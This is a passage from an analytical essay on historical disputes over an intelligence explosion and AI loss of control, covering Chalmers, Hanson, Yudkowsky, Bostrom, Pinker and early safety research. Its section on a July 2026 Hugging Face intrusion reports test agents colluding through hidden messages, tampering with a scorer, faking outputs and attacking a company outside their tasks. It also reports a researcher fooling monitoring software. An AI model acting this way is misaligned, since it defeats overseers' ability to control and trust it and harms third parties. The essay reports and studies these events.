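The assumption behind the steady gains is that an increase in a machine's intelligence produces a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the machines it can design. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis. He thought his argument might depend largely on whether it was true, and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators concentrated on it. Of the 26 commentaries, he counted about fifteen as at least sympathetic to the singularity and about ten as sceptical.

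McDermott accepted that machines might become more intelligent than people, but objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit, as in the last column of the table. Chalmers replied that he had ruled this out by counting a machine as the next in the series only if it was more intelligent than its designer by at least a fixed amount. This reply answers the objection to his logic, but it doesn't show that improvements of that size will continue.

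Gains don't have to shrink very fast to prevent an explosion. Suppose each generation's percentage gain were 10 divided by the generation's number, so that the first four gains were 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 per cent. Capability would have no upper limit, but it would take more than 600 generations to double. A critic of Good's argument therefore doesn't need to show that intelligence has a ceiling.

Chalmers defended the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He thought the difference in ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing as important. A slightly better designer might therefore produce a much better design. The example is less convincing than it looks, because Turing relied on earlier mathematicians, and many other people had to turn his ideas into working machines. It also shows only that a small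 difference in ability can have a large effect once, while an explosion would require this to happen repeatedly.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parallel that makes the difficulty clearer. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher who surpassed all existing teachers could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, presumably because pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. Chalmers thought designing AI might be different, since a designer can change the machine's brain as well as what it learns, but he admitted that the comparison deserved thought.

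He argued that even if intelligence soon levelled off, greater speed and numbers could have much the same effect. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of brilliant people did in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Five years contain about 158 million seconds, so this being would have to think at least 16 billion times as fast as one person. But most of the project's money went on factories and producing the material for the bombs. Faster thinking would have shortened the calculations and perhaps avoided some mistakes, but it would not have made uranium easier to separate.

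### What critics had already told Vinge

Economists and transhumanists had raised many of these objections twelve years before Chalmers's article. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's essay for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) because he thought conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one point long enough to test it. Thirteen responded, Vinge answered them, and everyone then argued for two weeks on the Extropians' mailing list.

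In his own comment, Hanson addressed the third premise. He described a common picture in which an engineer repeatedly makes himself 1 per cent smarter. If each round is equally hard, he finishes it faster than the last, and his intelligence soon becomes infinite. Hanson objected that people usually make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, yet the benefit of further schooling eventually declines. Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century, but the rise did not accelerate. Computers made engineers much more productive, but Moore's law did not speed up, because designing the next chip became harder too.

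Later research supports his example about chips. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress stayed exponential only because the industry kept adding people. An advocate of the explosion could answer that a company could copy a machine researcher far more quickly than it can train a human one. The evidence is strong that improvements get harder, but it can't show whether the difficulty would grow faster than the supply of machine researchers.

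Hanson also distinguished a jump from an acceleration. If AI makes research cheaper, the economy gains once, but this is no reason to expect permanently faster growth. For an explosion, each gain must produce another at least as large.

Max More did not see why human-level machines should quickly produce superintelligent ones. He pointed out that many human-level minds already existed, some of them studying intelligence, and they had not built a superintelligence. He also argued that a superintelligence would need money, the cooperation of companies and the results of experiments, and would often have to wait for them. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, wrote that if scientists could model nothing smarter than an insect, a computer a million times as powerful would only let them simulate many insects very fast.

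Max More looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself, and Robin Hanson expected people to upload their minds within about a century. Both questioned how suddenly such changes would come more than how important they would be.

Chaisson, who accepted acceleration but not a unique break, later explained his view in *Singularity Hypotheses*. He measured the complexity of stars, plants, brains and societies by the energy flowing through each gram per second. On this measure, complexity has grown at an increasing rate since the early universe, and he thought machines would continue the trend. His account barely conflicts with Chalmers's premises, since superintelligence could be an ordinary event in cosmic history and still be the largest that people ever experience. Energy flow also gives little indication of how long the change would take.

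### Could one project pull ahead of the world?

An explosion would be much more dangerous if it happened inside a single laboratory. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether this could happen on the blog Overcoming Bias, in posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI suddenly improving itself. According to the blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson thought the change would be more like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which many people built on one another's inventions.

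Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns tools that are good for improving one another, and plans to improve them in secret until it can produce almost anything more cheaply than its competitors. It then plans to take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success, and why anyone who doubted it should believe the same story about a small team with an AI.

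Hanson's closest historical example was Doug Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Six years later, Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents like those on today's web. He had a skilled team and had understood what computers could do earlier than almost anyone, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few great insights are rarely enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users.

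Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak a precedent. The mouse helped engineers work but did not improve the brains that designed the next tool, whereas an AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the designing. So he preferred to compare the arrival of such an AI to the appearance of animal brains and then of human ones. Humans came to dominate other animals quickly by evolutionary standards, and chimpanzees did not share in the benefits.

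Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on many of the factors that would decide the question. Hanson listed conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead of the others, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, or early success that makes later success easier. He also listed conditions that keep competitors close together, such as shared standards, leaks of information and dependence on one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. Hanson was not sure he understood this, and he did not see why AIs would benefit from early success more than human teams with good tools would.

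Hanson found it hard to believe that an AI could go from weak and unnoticed to taking over the world within a few weeks. Yudkowsky answered that a week seems short only to people, because a processor running at two billion cycles a second can perform about 10^15 sequential operations in that time. This is a good reason not to judge how fast an AI could improve by how fast people work, but it doesn't show that a machine could find the right improvements in 10^15 steps or test them without waiting for the outside world.

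Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 whether the leaders of an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Hanson reported in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that he won the audience vote, but added that the win probably had little to do with him, since contrarians usually win such debates. He still thought it very unlikely that one team would find a single design innovation powerful enough for Yudkowsky's scenario.

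Hanson still expected rapid growth. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his later forecast that the world economy will probably enter a transition in the next few centuries. The transition would last about a decade, after which the economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. Doubling every three months means growing sixteenfold in a year, which many people would call an explosion. Hanson expected this growth to occur across the whole economy, with no single laboratory owning it.

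Later events have given each side some support. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go, played against itself for three days, and then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A machine can evidently surpass all human players quickly and without their help. But Go has an exact score and needs no experiments in the outside world, and AlphaGo Zero improved its play without redesigning its own method of learning.

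The development of language models looks more like Hanson's account. Google published the transformer, and its competitors used it to build their own models, so the spread of information clearly helped rivals keep up. Leading companies now publish less of their research, so by Hanson's list of factors, one of them is probably more likely to pull ahead than before.

### Machines that do AI research

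No machine yet meets Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, so nobody can test the third premise directly. But Chalmers noted that self-improvement might begin below human level, if a machine with limited abilities were good enough at improving AI. Companies can look for early signs of this, because they already use AI in their own research.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its measurements showed no sustained doubling of pace. This bears on the third premise, since an explosion needs AI to make further progress in AI much faster, but it doesn't address whether machines will match people. It is also a company's report about itself, like the redacted data behind Lifland and colleagues' revised forecast.

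A company can hand much of its research to AI and still speed it up only modestly. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the other half at the same speed as before, research would go twice as fast. If AI did 90 per cent, research would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent, a hundred times as fast. Real AI systems take time and make mistakes, so the gains would be smaller.

Most of the acceleration in this calculation comes from automating the last few tasks. The lack of a sustained doubling is therefore good evidence that no explosion is under way yet, but weaker evidence about what would happen if AI could replace a company's whole research staff. Sceptics can reply that the last tasks may be the hardest to automate, and that some of them, such as waiting for a large training run to finish, are not really tasks for a researcher.

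Even a large acceleration alone would not confirm the proportionality thesis. If AI doubled the pace of research once and the pace then stayed there, Hanson's one-time jump would explain it. Under Good's argument, the faster research would produce AI that speeds up research again, by at least as much. To tell the two apart, researchers would need comparable measurements over several generations of models, and would have to separate the effect of better AI from that of the chips and staff that companies were adding at the same time.

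## Third dispute: whether such machines would escape control

The advocates of preparation thought that a capable machine with the wrong goal would harm people and resist correction. The AAAI panel of 2009 was sceptical about any large-scale loss of control, and Brooks expected engineers to add controls once robots needed them. The dispute became much more public in 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Many of the critics who joined it then argued that machines would not come to hate people, but Bostrom had not claimed that they would.

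### Indifference and malevolence

The advocates had rejected the idea of hateful machines since Yudkowsky's work of 2001, and neither Bostrom's paperclip maker of 2003 nor Omohundro's chess program of 2008 was hostile to anyone. Eden compared such machines to people who have nothing against ants but destroy an anthill while building a motorway.

The critics wrote instead about malicious machines. The philosopher John Searle dismissed the danger of a "maliciously motivated superintelligence" in the *New York Review of Books* of 9 October 2014. A month later Brooks wrote in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that it was a mistake to worry about "malevolent AI anytime in the next few hundred years". The biologist Mark Pagel saw no reason to think that more intelligent machines would become "evil, manipulative, self-interested" in *Machines That Can Think Will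 Do More Good Than Harm* (2015).

Some critics had an excuse. Brooks was answering newspaper articles and famous people from outside AI, and mentioned films in which computers murder their makers. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) acknowledged that critics might be responding to arguments they had heard from other people. Searle had less excuse, because he was reviewing Bostrom's book. According to MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), the book explicitly leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, which Searle did not mention.

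Russell replied to Brooks and others that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". FHI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, said his reply described its own position. Russell also stated the problem mathematically. If a machine controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values as it looks for the best result.

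For example, a program might divide £10 million between a dam's electricity output and flood protection for the town below. If its objective counts only electricity, every pound spent on protection lowers its score, because that pound could have gone to electricity. The highest-scoring plan therefore spends nothing on protection. If protection cost nothing, removing it would not raise the score, so Russell's argument applies only where the things people care about compete with the machine's objective.

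### A tool without goals

Brooks's second argument, which does not depend on malevolence, was that deep learning could teach a machine to recognise cats but could not give it intentions or overarching goals. He suggested that the Roomba might have more volition than any other robot in the world. It finds its way around furniture that somebody has moved, and circles a patch of floor until its sensors stop detecting dirt. But it treats a person like any other obstacle and has no concept of a house.

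Searle went further and denied that a computer could have any motivation without being conscious. In his view, Deep Blue did not literally play chess, because it was not conscious of playing. He accepted that a programmer could build a robot that kills everyone it sees, but argued that a computer has no beliefs or desires of its own that could lead it to kill.

In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) replied that the danger lies in what a machine does. Google had worked hard to make its driverless cars safe, although nobody thought they were conscious. MIRI gave the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of defective code. It also imagined a person playing Deep Blue for his life, who would care how good its moves were and not whether it met a philosopher's definition of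 a chess player.

This is enough to answer Searle, but the Knight Capital example shows only that mindless software can do great damage. The firm's program did nothing to keep itself running, and Brooks was right that the robots of 2014 could do very little of the planning that self-preservation would require.

His description no longer fits the leading systems. Companies now use AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and operate other software to do so. METR, a research organisation that tests such agents, found in its *Progress Report* (2026) that they could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. People can often predict what these agents will do by asking what would complete the task, whether or not the agents have goals in Searle's sense.

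### Whether only evolution produces a will to survive

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, argued that fear of AI came from confusing intelligence with motivation, and accused the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. He argued that some people want to dominate others because natural selection shaped their brains in a competition for mates and resources, a history that designed machines don't share. The social psychologist Roy Baumeister (2015), in *Machines Think but Don't Want, and Hence Aren't Dangerous*, likewise argued that a computer does not care about survival, since it isn't alive and did not evolve. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made much the same case with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *Scientific American* in 2019.

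Pinker's remark that being smart is not the same as wanting something is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but the two disagreed about what a machine would do to achieve its goals. Bostrom wrote that even a superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would often have reason to acquire resources and remove threats. Russell made the same point to LeCun with the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Even without a survival instinct, the robot would have reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

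MIRI added that an invasive species can wipe out its competitors without hating them. That example is a poor answer to Pinker because invasive species evolved to survive and reproduce. Russell's robot is a better answer because its designers gave it only an errand to run.

The coffee example shows what an ideal planner would do, but real machines may be quite different. Eden pointed out that Omohundro's argument covers only certain machines, such as those that improve themselves and maximise a utility function, and only under particular conditions, such as free markets. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested that intelligence might be a collection of methods for particular tasks, with no neat formula behind it. A machine like that might not pursue any goal consistently enough to protect it.

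Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote Shah's suggestion in *AI Risk Skepticism* and answer that a machine that had mastered all human methods would still be dangerous. They may be right, but they would need an argument other than Omohundro's to show it.

Language models have also weakened Pinker's argument, in a way that neither he nor Bostrom discussed in these exchanges. The models learn from human writing, which is full of people who protect themselves and seek power, so their designers could pass on some of these evolved tendencies without meaning to.

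### Whether an intelligent machine would know what people meant

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker called scenarios in which a machine follows an instruction too literally "self-refuting". He argued that they require people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and a machine that can work out how to rewire human brains but not what its makers wanted. In his view, intelligence includes the abilities to balance conflicting goals and to interpret what a speaker means, so engineers could not forget to install them.

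The usual reply is that a machine might understand its makers perfectly and still not do what they want. A tax lawyer may know exactly what the legislators intended and use a loophole anyway. Pinker's own view that being smart is not the same as wanting something supports this reply, since it implies that a machine could understand people's wishes without wanting to fulfil them.

Pinker's objection still works against the crudest stories, in which a machine takes an ordinary request in an absurd way. People rarely have to warn a chatbot against such readings. If engineers could make a machine's goal "do what we meant", greater intelligence would make it better at following instructions. The advocates doubted that training would reliably produce that goal. A machine might pass its tests after learning the wrong thing, such as doing whatever earns approval, like the network in Yudkowsky's tank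 story.

### Repairs and the off switch

Pinker expected roboticists to add safeguards with the same common sense that went into table saws and food processors. He thought progress would be slow, with "humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". By 2019 he also cited the historical decline in accidental deaths. In advanced societies, death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, largely because governments and engineers learned from accident statistics.

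He also thought a rebellious machine would be an "impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation, because it would need people to build its processors and power supply. His simple remedy for worries about an all-powerful, tamperproof computer was not to build one. LeCun told Russell that only rather incompetent designers would leave themselves no way to add new terms to a machine's objective when it misbehaved.

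The safety record is impressive, but accident statistics exist only after people have been hurt. Engineers could fix the table saw because it did not interfere, whereas Omohundro's chess program would have reason to. Pinker's remedy also works only if everyone follows it, and Hibbard expected people to neglect the dangers of superintelligent machines while using them to compete with one another.

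Shah gave a more careful version of Pinker's argument. He thought AI systems would probably fail in small ways before they failed in ways that could cause extinction, and that people would learn from the small failures. He noted that researchers had begun to work on fairness after somebody noticed that AI systems were treating people unfairly. By Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's account, he put the chance that things would go well by default at 90 per cent. They reply that nobody knows how fast AI will improve or how it will fail. That uncertainty justifies caution, but it gives no reason to expect the first failure to be fatal. But Shah's estimate still leaves a 10 per cent chance that things go badly, which is more than enough for Bostrom's case for preparing.

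Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy believe the risk is serious, and they classify objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", so they assume from the outset that the sceptics are wrong. Their survey is still useful for checking which objections exist. Many of those they collect concern timing or priorities, and others concern how many conditions a catastrophe would require, a point Nordmann also made. They also point out that a machine under complete human control could still cause a disaster in the wrong hands.

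### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Until recently, both sides had to argue about control from analogies and imaginary machines. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings.

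In the test, each agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves the attack worked. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks.

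The flags alone would apparently have been enough to pass. But the agents assumed in their written reasoning that the automatic scorer would also check how they got the flags, so they spent days trying to fool it or tamper with it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, written before the investigators published their findings, said the agents wanted to steal solutions. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

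This is good evidence for the early claim that a machine may pursue its goal by means its makers never intended. The agents had the narrow goal of passing a test, and they attacked a company that was not the target of any task. In 2014 Hibbard warned of machines that tamper with the source of approval for their actions, and Omohundro had described a program that stops playing chess and changes its count of wins.

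The agents also behaved more like Bostrom's indifferent machine than a malevolent one. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the *Brief independent investigation* reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although many looked for ways to falsify records that the scorer might read. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked outputs, all of which were small tests.

This case counts against Pinker's argument about understanding. The agents that joined the attack misunderstood the scorer, so they were far from the brilliant machines he had in mind, but they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

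The evidence on survival and power is less clear. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer responded. This behavior is compatible with Omohundro's view that survival matters only as a means to a goal, but not with an animal's survival instinct. However, some of these agents had reasoned that they were already disqualified, so they had little to lose. Agents also sought passwords and shared computing resources, apparently for their tasks. Before the incident, METR had reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions. But it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

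The incident also showed a weakness in the idea that engineers could simply switch a machine off, because they must first know that they need to. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents were carrying out the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. Once OpenAI knew, it moved to contain the agents, and nothing in the investigators' findings suggests that the agents could have prevented this.

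That fits what METR had found earlier in the year, when it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running through a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. One of its researchers also spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. However, monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes.

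The Hugging Face case was unusually large but not unique. According to The Decoder, METR says Anthropic has reported agents escaping from restricted environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

The investigation had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove confidential material, though the investigators said they had noted any important removals. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype the company never intended to release. The agents under investigation had also been told to break into software, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of how an agent would behave when doing office work.

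The events in July did not test the larger claims about superintelligence. The agents made obvious mistakes, depended on computers that people ran, and did not take permanent control of anything. Nobody has yet faced a machine that can outplan the people trying to stop it, so nobody knows whether Pinker's screwdriver would work against one.

One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. Shah's optimism depends on many such warnings occurring and on companies fixing the underlying fault, not just blocking the route the agents took. Whether more warnings will come before a disaster depends largely on how quickly the machines improve, and one incident isn't enough to determine that.

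## Fourth dispute: whether it was too early to act, and how opinion changed

A researcher could accept that a superintelligent machine might escape control and still see no point in working on the problem in 2010 or 2015. Nobody knew what such a machine would look like, so a safeguard developed then might not fit it. Some critics also thought early work did harm by drawing attention and money away from problems AI was already causing.

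### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng gave this argument its best-known form. He had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before becoming chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from February 2015, quotes him as saying that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In a few hundred years, he said, people might be dying of pollution in crowded Martian colonies, but nobody could do anything useful about that now. He added that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and that he did not know how to work on it productively.

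Ng thought human-level AI would need very different methods. Translation programs had been trained on almost all the parallel English and Chinese text in existence, far more than any person could read, and still translated much worse than people. Machines still need vastly more text than a person does, but this has held them back less than Ng expected, and they now translate far better than they did then.

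He was more worried about jobs. In early 2015 he named widespread unemployment as the worst case, according to InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015). Two years later he told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI was helping to "whitewash" the loss of jobs.

Russell replied in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Like the advocates, he argued that people should allow for how long a solution might take. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he reasoned, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. He also thought the comparison with Mars was false, because nobody was moving billions of people there, while companies and governments were already spending heavily on more capable AI. He compared this spending to a plan to move humanity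 to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived.

The asteroid comparison is a good answer to anyone who says only that the danger is distant. But Ng's main objection was that researchers had nothing to work on yet. He could reply that astronomers know how asteroids move, so engineers could start designing a way to deflect one tomorrow. The comparison with colonists who have no air is better, because planners would know that people need to breathe long before anyone chose a rocket. The advocates similarly claimed to know that a capable machine with a badly specified goal would do damage and resist correction, whatever its design. Researchers could find out whether that was enough to begin useful work only by trying.

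LeCun's position was between the two. According to a commenter in the forum discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, LeCun agreed in a talk that important issues would arise once human-level AI was near. He wanted people to discuss them but not to act yet, partly because he thought the public overestimated the risk.

### Deep learning and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

By the time Ng made his comparison, AI was changing quickly. In 2012 a neural network built by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two of his students won a contest to identify objects in photographs. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. Other laboratories soon adopted the same methods.

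Also in 2012, Hassabis met Elon Musk, who ran the rocket company SpaceX, at a conference organised by Thiel. Musk said that colonising Mars would help with overpopulation and other problems on Earth. According to Firstpost's *Elon Musk left speechless when someone pointed out glaring flaw*, Hassabis, whose own company aimed to build an AI more intelligent than people, answered that such an AI could follow the colonists to Mars. This alarmed Musk, who had apparently not thought of it.

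Two years later the subject reached a much wider public. On 1 May 2014 *The Independent* published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, which the physicist Stephen Hawking wrote with Russell and two other physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. A film about a superintelligent machine had just opened, and they warned readers not to dismiss the idea as science fiction. They argued that if an alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, people would not just reply "OK, call us when you get here". Yet hardly anyone outside a few small charities and university centres, including MIRI and Bostrom's institute, was doing serious research on the arrival of superintelligence. But the aliens in this comparison have said they are coming, and many AI researchers doubted that superintelligence would arrive within decades.

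Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* followed that summer. It opens with a fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl to help them. One sparrow suggests learning how to tame owls first, but most of the flock flies off to look for an egg. The few who stay behind soon find that taming is very hard to learn without an owl to practise on, but they keep trying because the others could return with an egg at any time. With this fable, Bostrom conceded Ng's main point before Ng made it, but he still thought the work should start.

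Much of the book developed arguments that Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom himself had already published. It also examined possible safeguards in more detail than earlier writers had. People could limit a machine's abilities, for example by installing tripwires that shut it down, or try to shape its goals. Bostrom also gave the name "treacherous turn" to the danger that a machine behaves well only while people can still correct it.

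The book impressed many readers outside the field but irritated some inside it. Russell quotes a review in *The Economist*, which concluded that introducing a second intelligent species deserved "hard thinking". Edward Geist, a nuclear security researcher, wrote in a review quoted in Slashdot's *Answering Elon Musk On the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that Bostrom offered "a solution that will not work to a problem that probably does not exist". But he agreed that it was time to take the ethics and politics of AI seriously.

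In *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses*, a guide for university teachers, Burton, Koenig and colleagues (2017) called the book "highly influential" and connected it with public warnings from Musk and Bill Gates. They thought that the singularity was probably unlikely compared with problems such as job losses, but that the stakes were extremely high. By 2017 a teaching guide could include this judgement, which Bostrom had needed to argue for in 2003.

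### A letter that almost everyone could sign

From 2 to 5 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that Tegmark, Tallinn and others had founded the previous year, brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and ethicists in San Juan, Puerto Rico. About 80 people came, according to the Josef Korbel School of International Studies, one of whose professors attended. Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015) says that the organisers admitted no journalists and that nobody could repeat what a participant had said without permission. These rules let researchers discuss the subject seriously without their remarks appearing in the press.

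The meeting led to an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced it on 11 January with more than 70 signatures, and the total eventually passed 11,000. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro signed, but so did LeCun, Norvig and Etzioni. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, another pioneer of neural networks, also signed. So did Horvitz, Selman, Mitchell and Boden, who had served on the AAAI panel that saw no emergency in 2009. AAAI's magazine later printed the text as a *Letter to the Editor*.

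People who disagreed so sharply could all sign the letter because it asked for very little. It says that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" and that research towards this is important and timely, but it does not mention superintelligence or extinction. A signature shows that a researcher considered safety research respectable, but reveals little about how worried they were.

The attached research programme was more specific. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the published version, gave more than half their space to short-term problems such as unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and liability. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, they noted, the manufacturers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. They divided the technical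 work into four parts:

- **Verification**: proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- **Validity**: making sure the requirements are the right ones. A robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible could keep emptying its container and collecting the same dirt again.
- **Security**: stopping outsiders from manipulating the system.
- **Control**: keeping the ability to correct a system after it has started running.

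The long-term programme used the same four headings for machines that might surpass people. Validity included machines that learn human values, and control included Omohundro's problem of a machine that avoids being switched off. This partly answered the charge of distraction by putting the work critics wanted and the work they thought premature into one engineering programme. Russell and colleagues justified the long-term part by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth a modest premium even though the house will probably not burn down. Unlike insurers, who already know how to write a policy, researchers did not yet know which work would provide protection.

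On 15 January Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots quotes him as explaining that "AI safety is important".

### A study meant to last a hundred years

Meanwhile, Horvitz was turning the AAAI panel into a long-running study. He proposed it to Stanford University early in 2014, and Stanford accepted it that June. A standing committee would appoint a new panel every five years to report on AI's effects. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 18 possible topics, only one of which was loss of control. He thought delays in using helpful AI, in medicine for example, would probably continue to matter more than the concerns some people had raised.

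But he wanted somebody to examine those concerns. "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted," he wrote. Researchers might show that the feared outcomes were infeasible, or find ways to make them less likely. He also asked whether premature anxiety could slow or stop valuable research. His views had not changed much since 2009, but he now had an institution that could return to the question as the evidence changed.

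Its first report, in 2016, stated that there was no race of superhuman robots "on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell was astonished, and compared the panel to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He attributed the sentence to tribalism, since the report offered no evidence for it. He overstated his case when he called this the first time serious AI researchers had publicly described human-level AI as impossible, because the sentence was about robots like those in films and included the word "probably". But some researchers did hold that view. In Etzioni's poll the same year, a quarter of AAAI's Fellows said that superintelligence would never arrive.

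### The charge of Luddism

In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse. Its announcement, ITIF (2016), reports that they won 27 per cent of a public vote, ahead of nine other nominees, including campaigners against killer robots and states that banned red-light cameras. The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, complained that Musk and Hawking were frightening politicians and the public, and that this would probably erode support for AI research.

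Eden protested that such attacks were meant to make the debate itself illegitimate, and said the think tank had called Musk and Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". The announcement doesn't use that phrase, and Atkinson said that neither man was personally a Luddite. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* called the awards dumb.

Etzioni made a similar complaint that September in MIT Technology Review. *No, the Experts Don’t Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (2016) traced the alarming headlines mainly to Bostrom and argued that predictions of doom often ignored the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell answered in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that engineers who study meltdowns are not ignoring the benefits of cheap electricity. They also pointed out that Bostrom had asked highly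 cited AI researchers about danger, which Etzioni had not. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. Only 29 had replied, so this was about 15 people, but it refutes the claim that only people outside the field were worried.

Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He was not hostile to safety research. He had signed the 2015 letter, and in a 1994 paper with Daniel Weld he had argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe.

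Atkinson's fear for research funding proved wrong. Investment in AI grew enormously over the next decade, and the warnings may even have added to it. Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015, partly because he worried about who would control advanced AI. Concern about superintelligence had also helped start DeepMind five years earlier, and both laboratories were founded to build general AI.

### Why researchers changed their minds

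Selman, who co-chaired the 2009 panel, gives the best account of the change by one of its members. In his slides, he recalls that the members had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, alarmist and perhaps overhyped.

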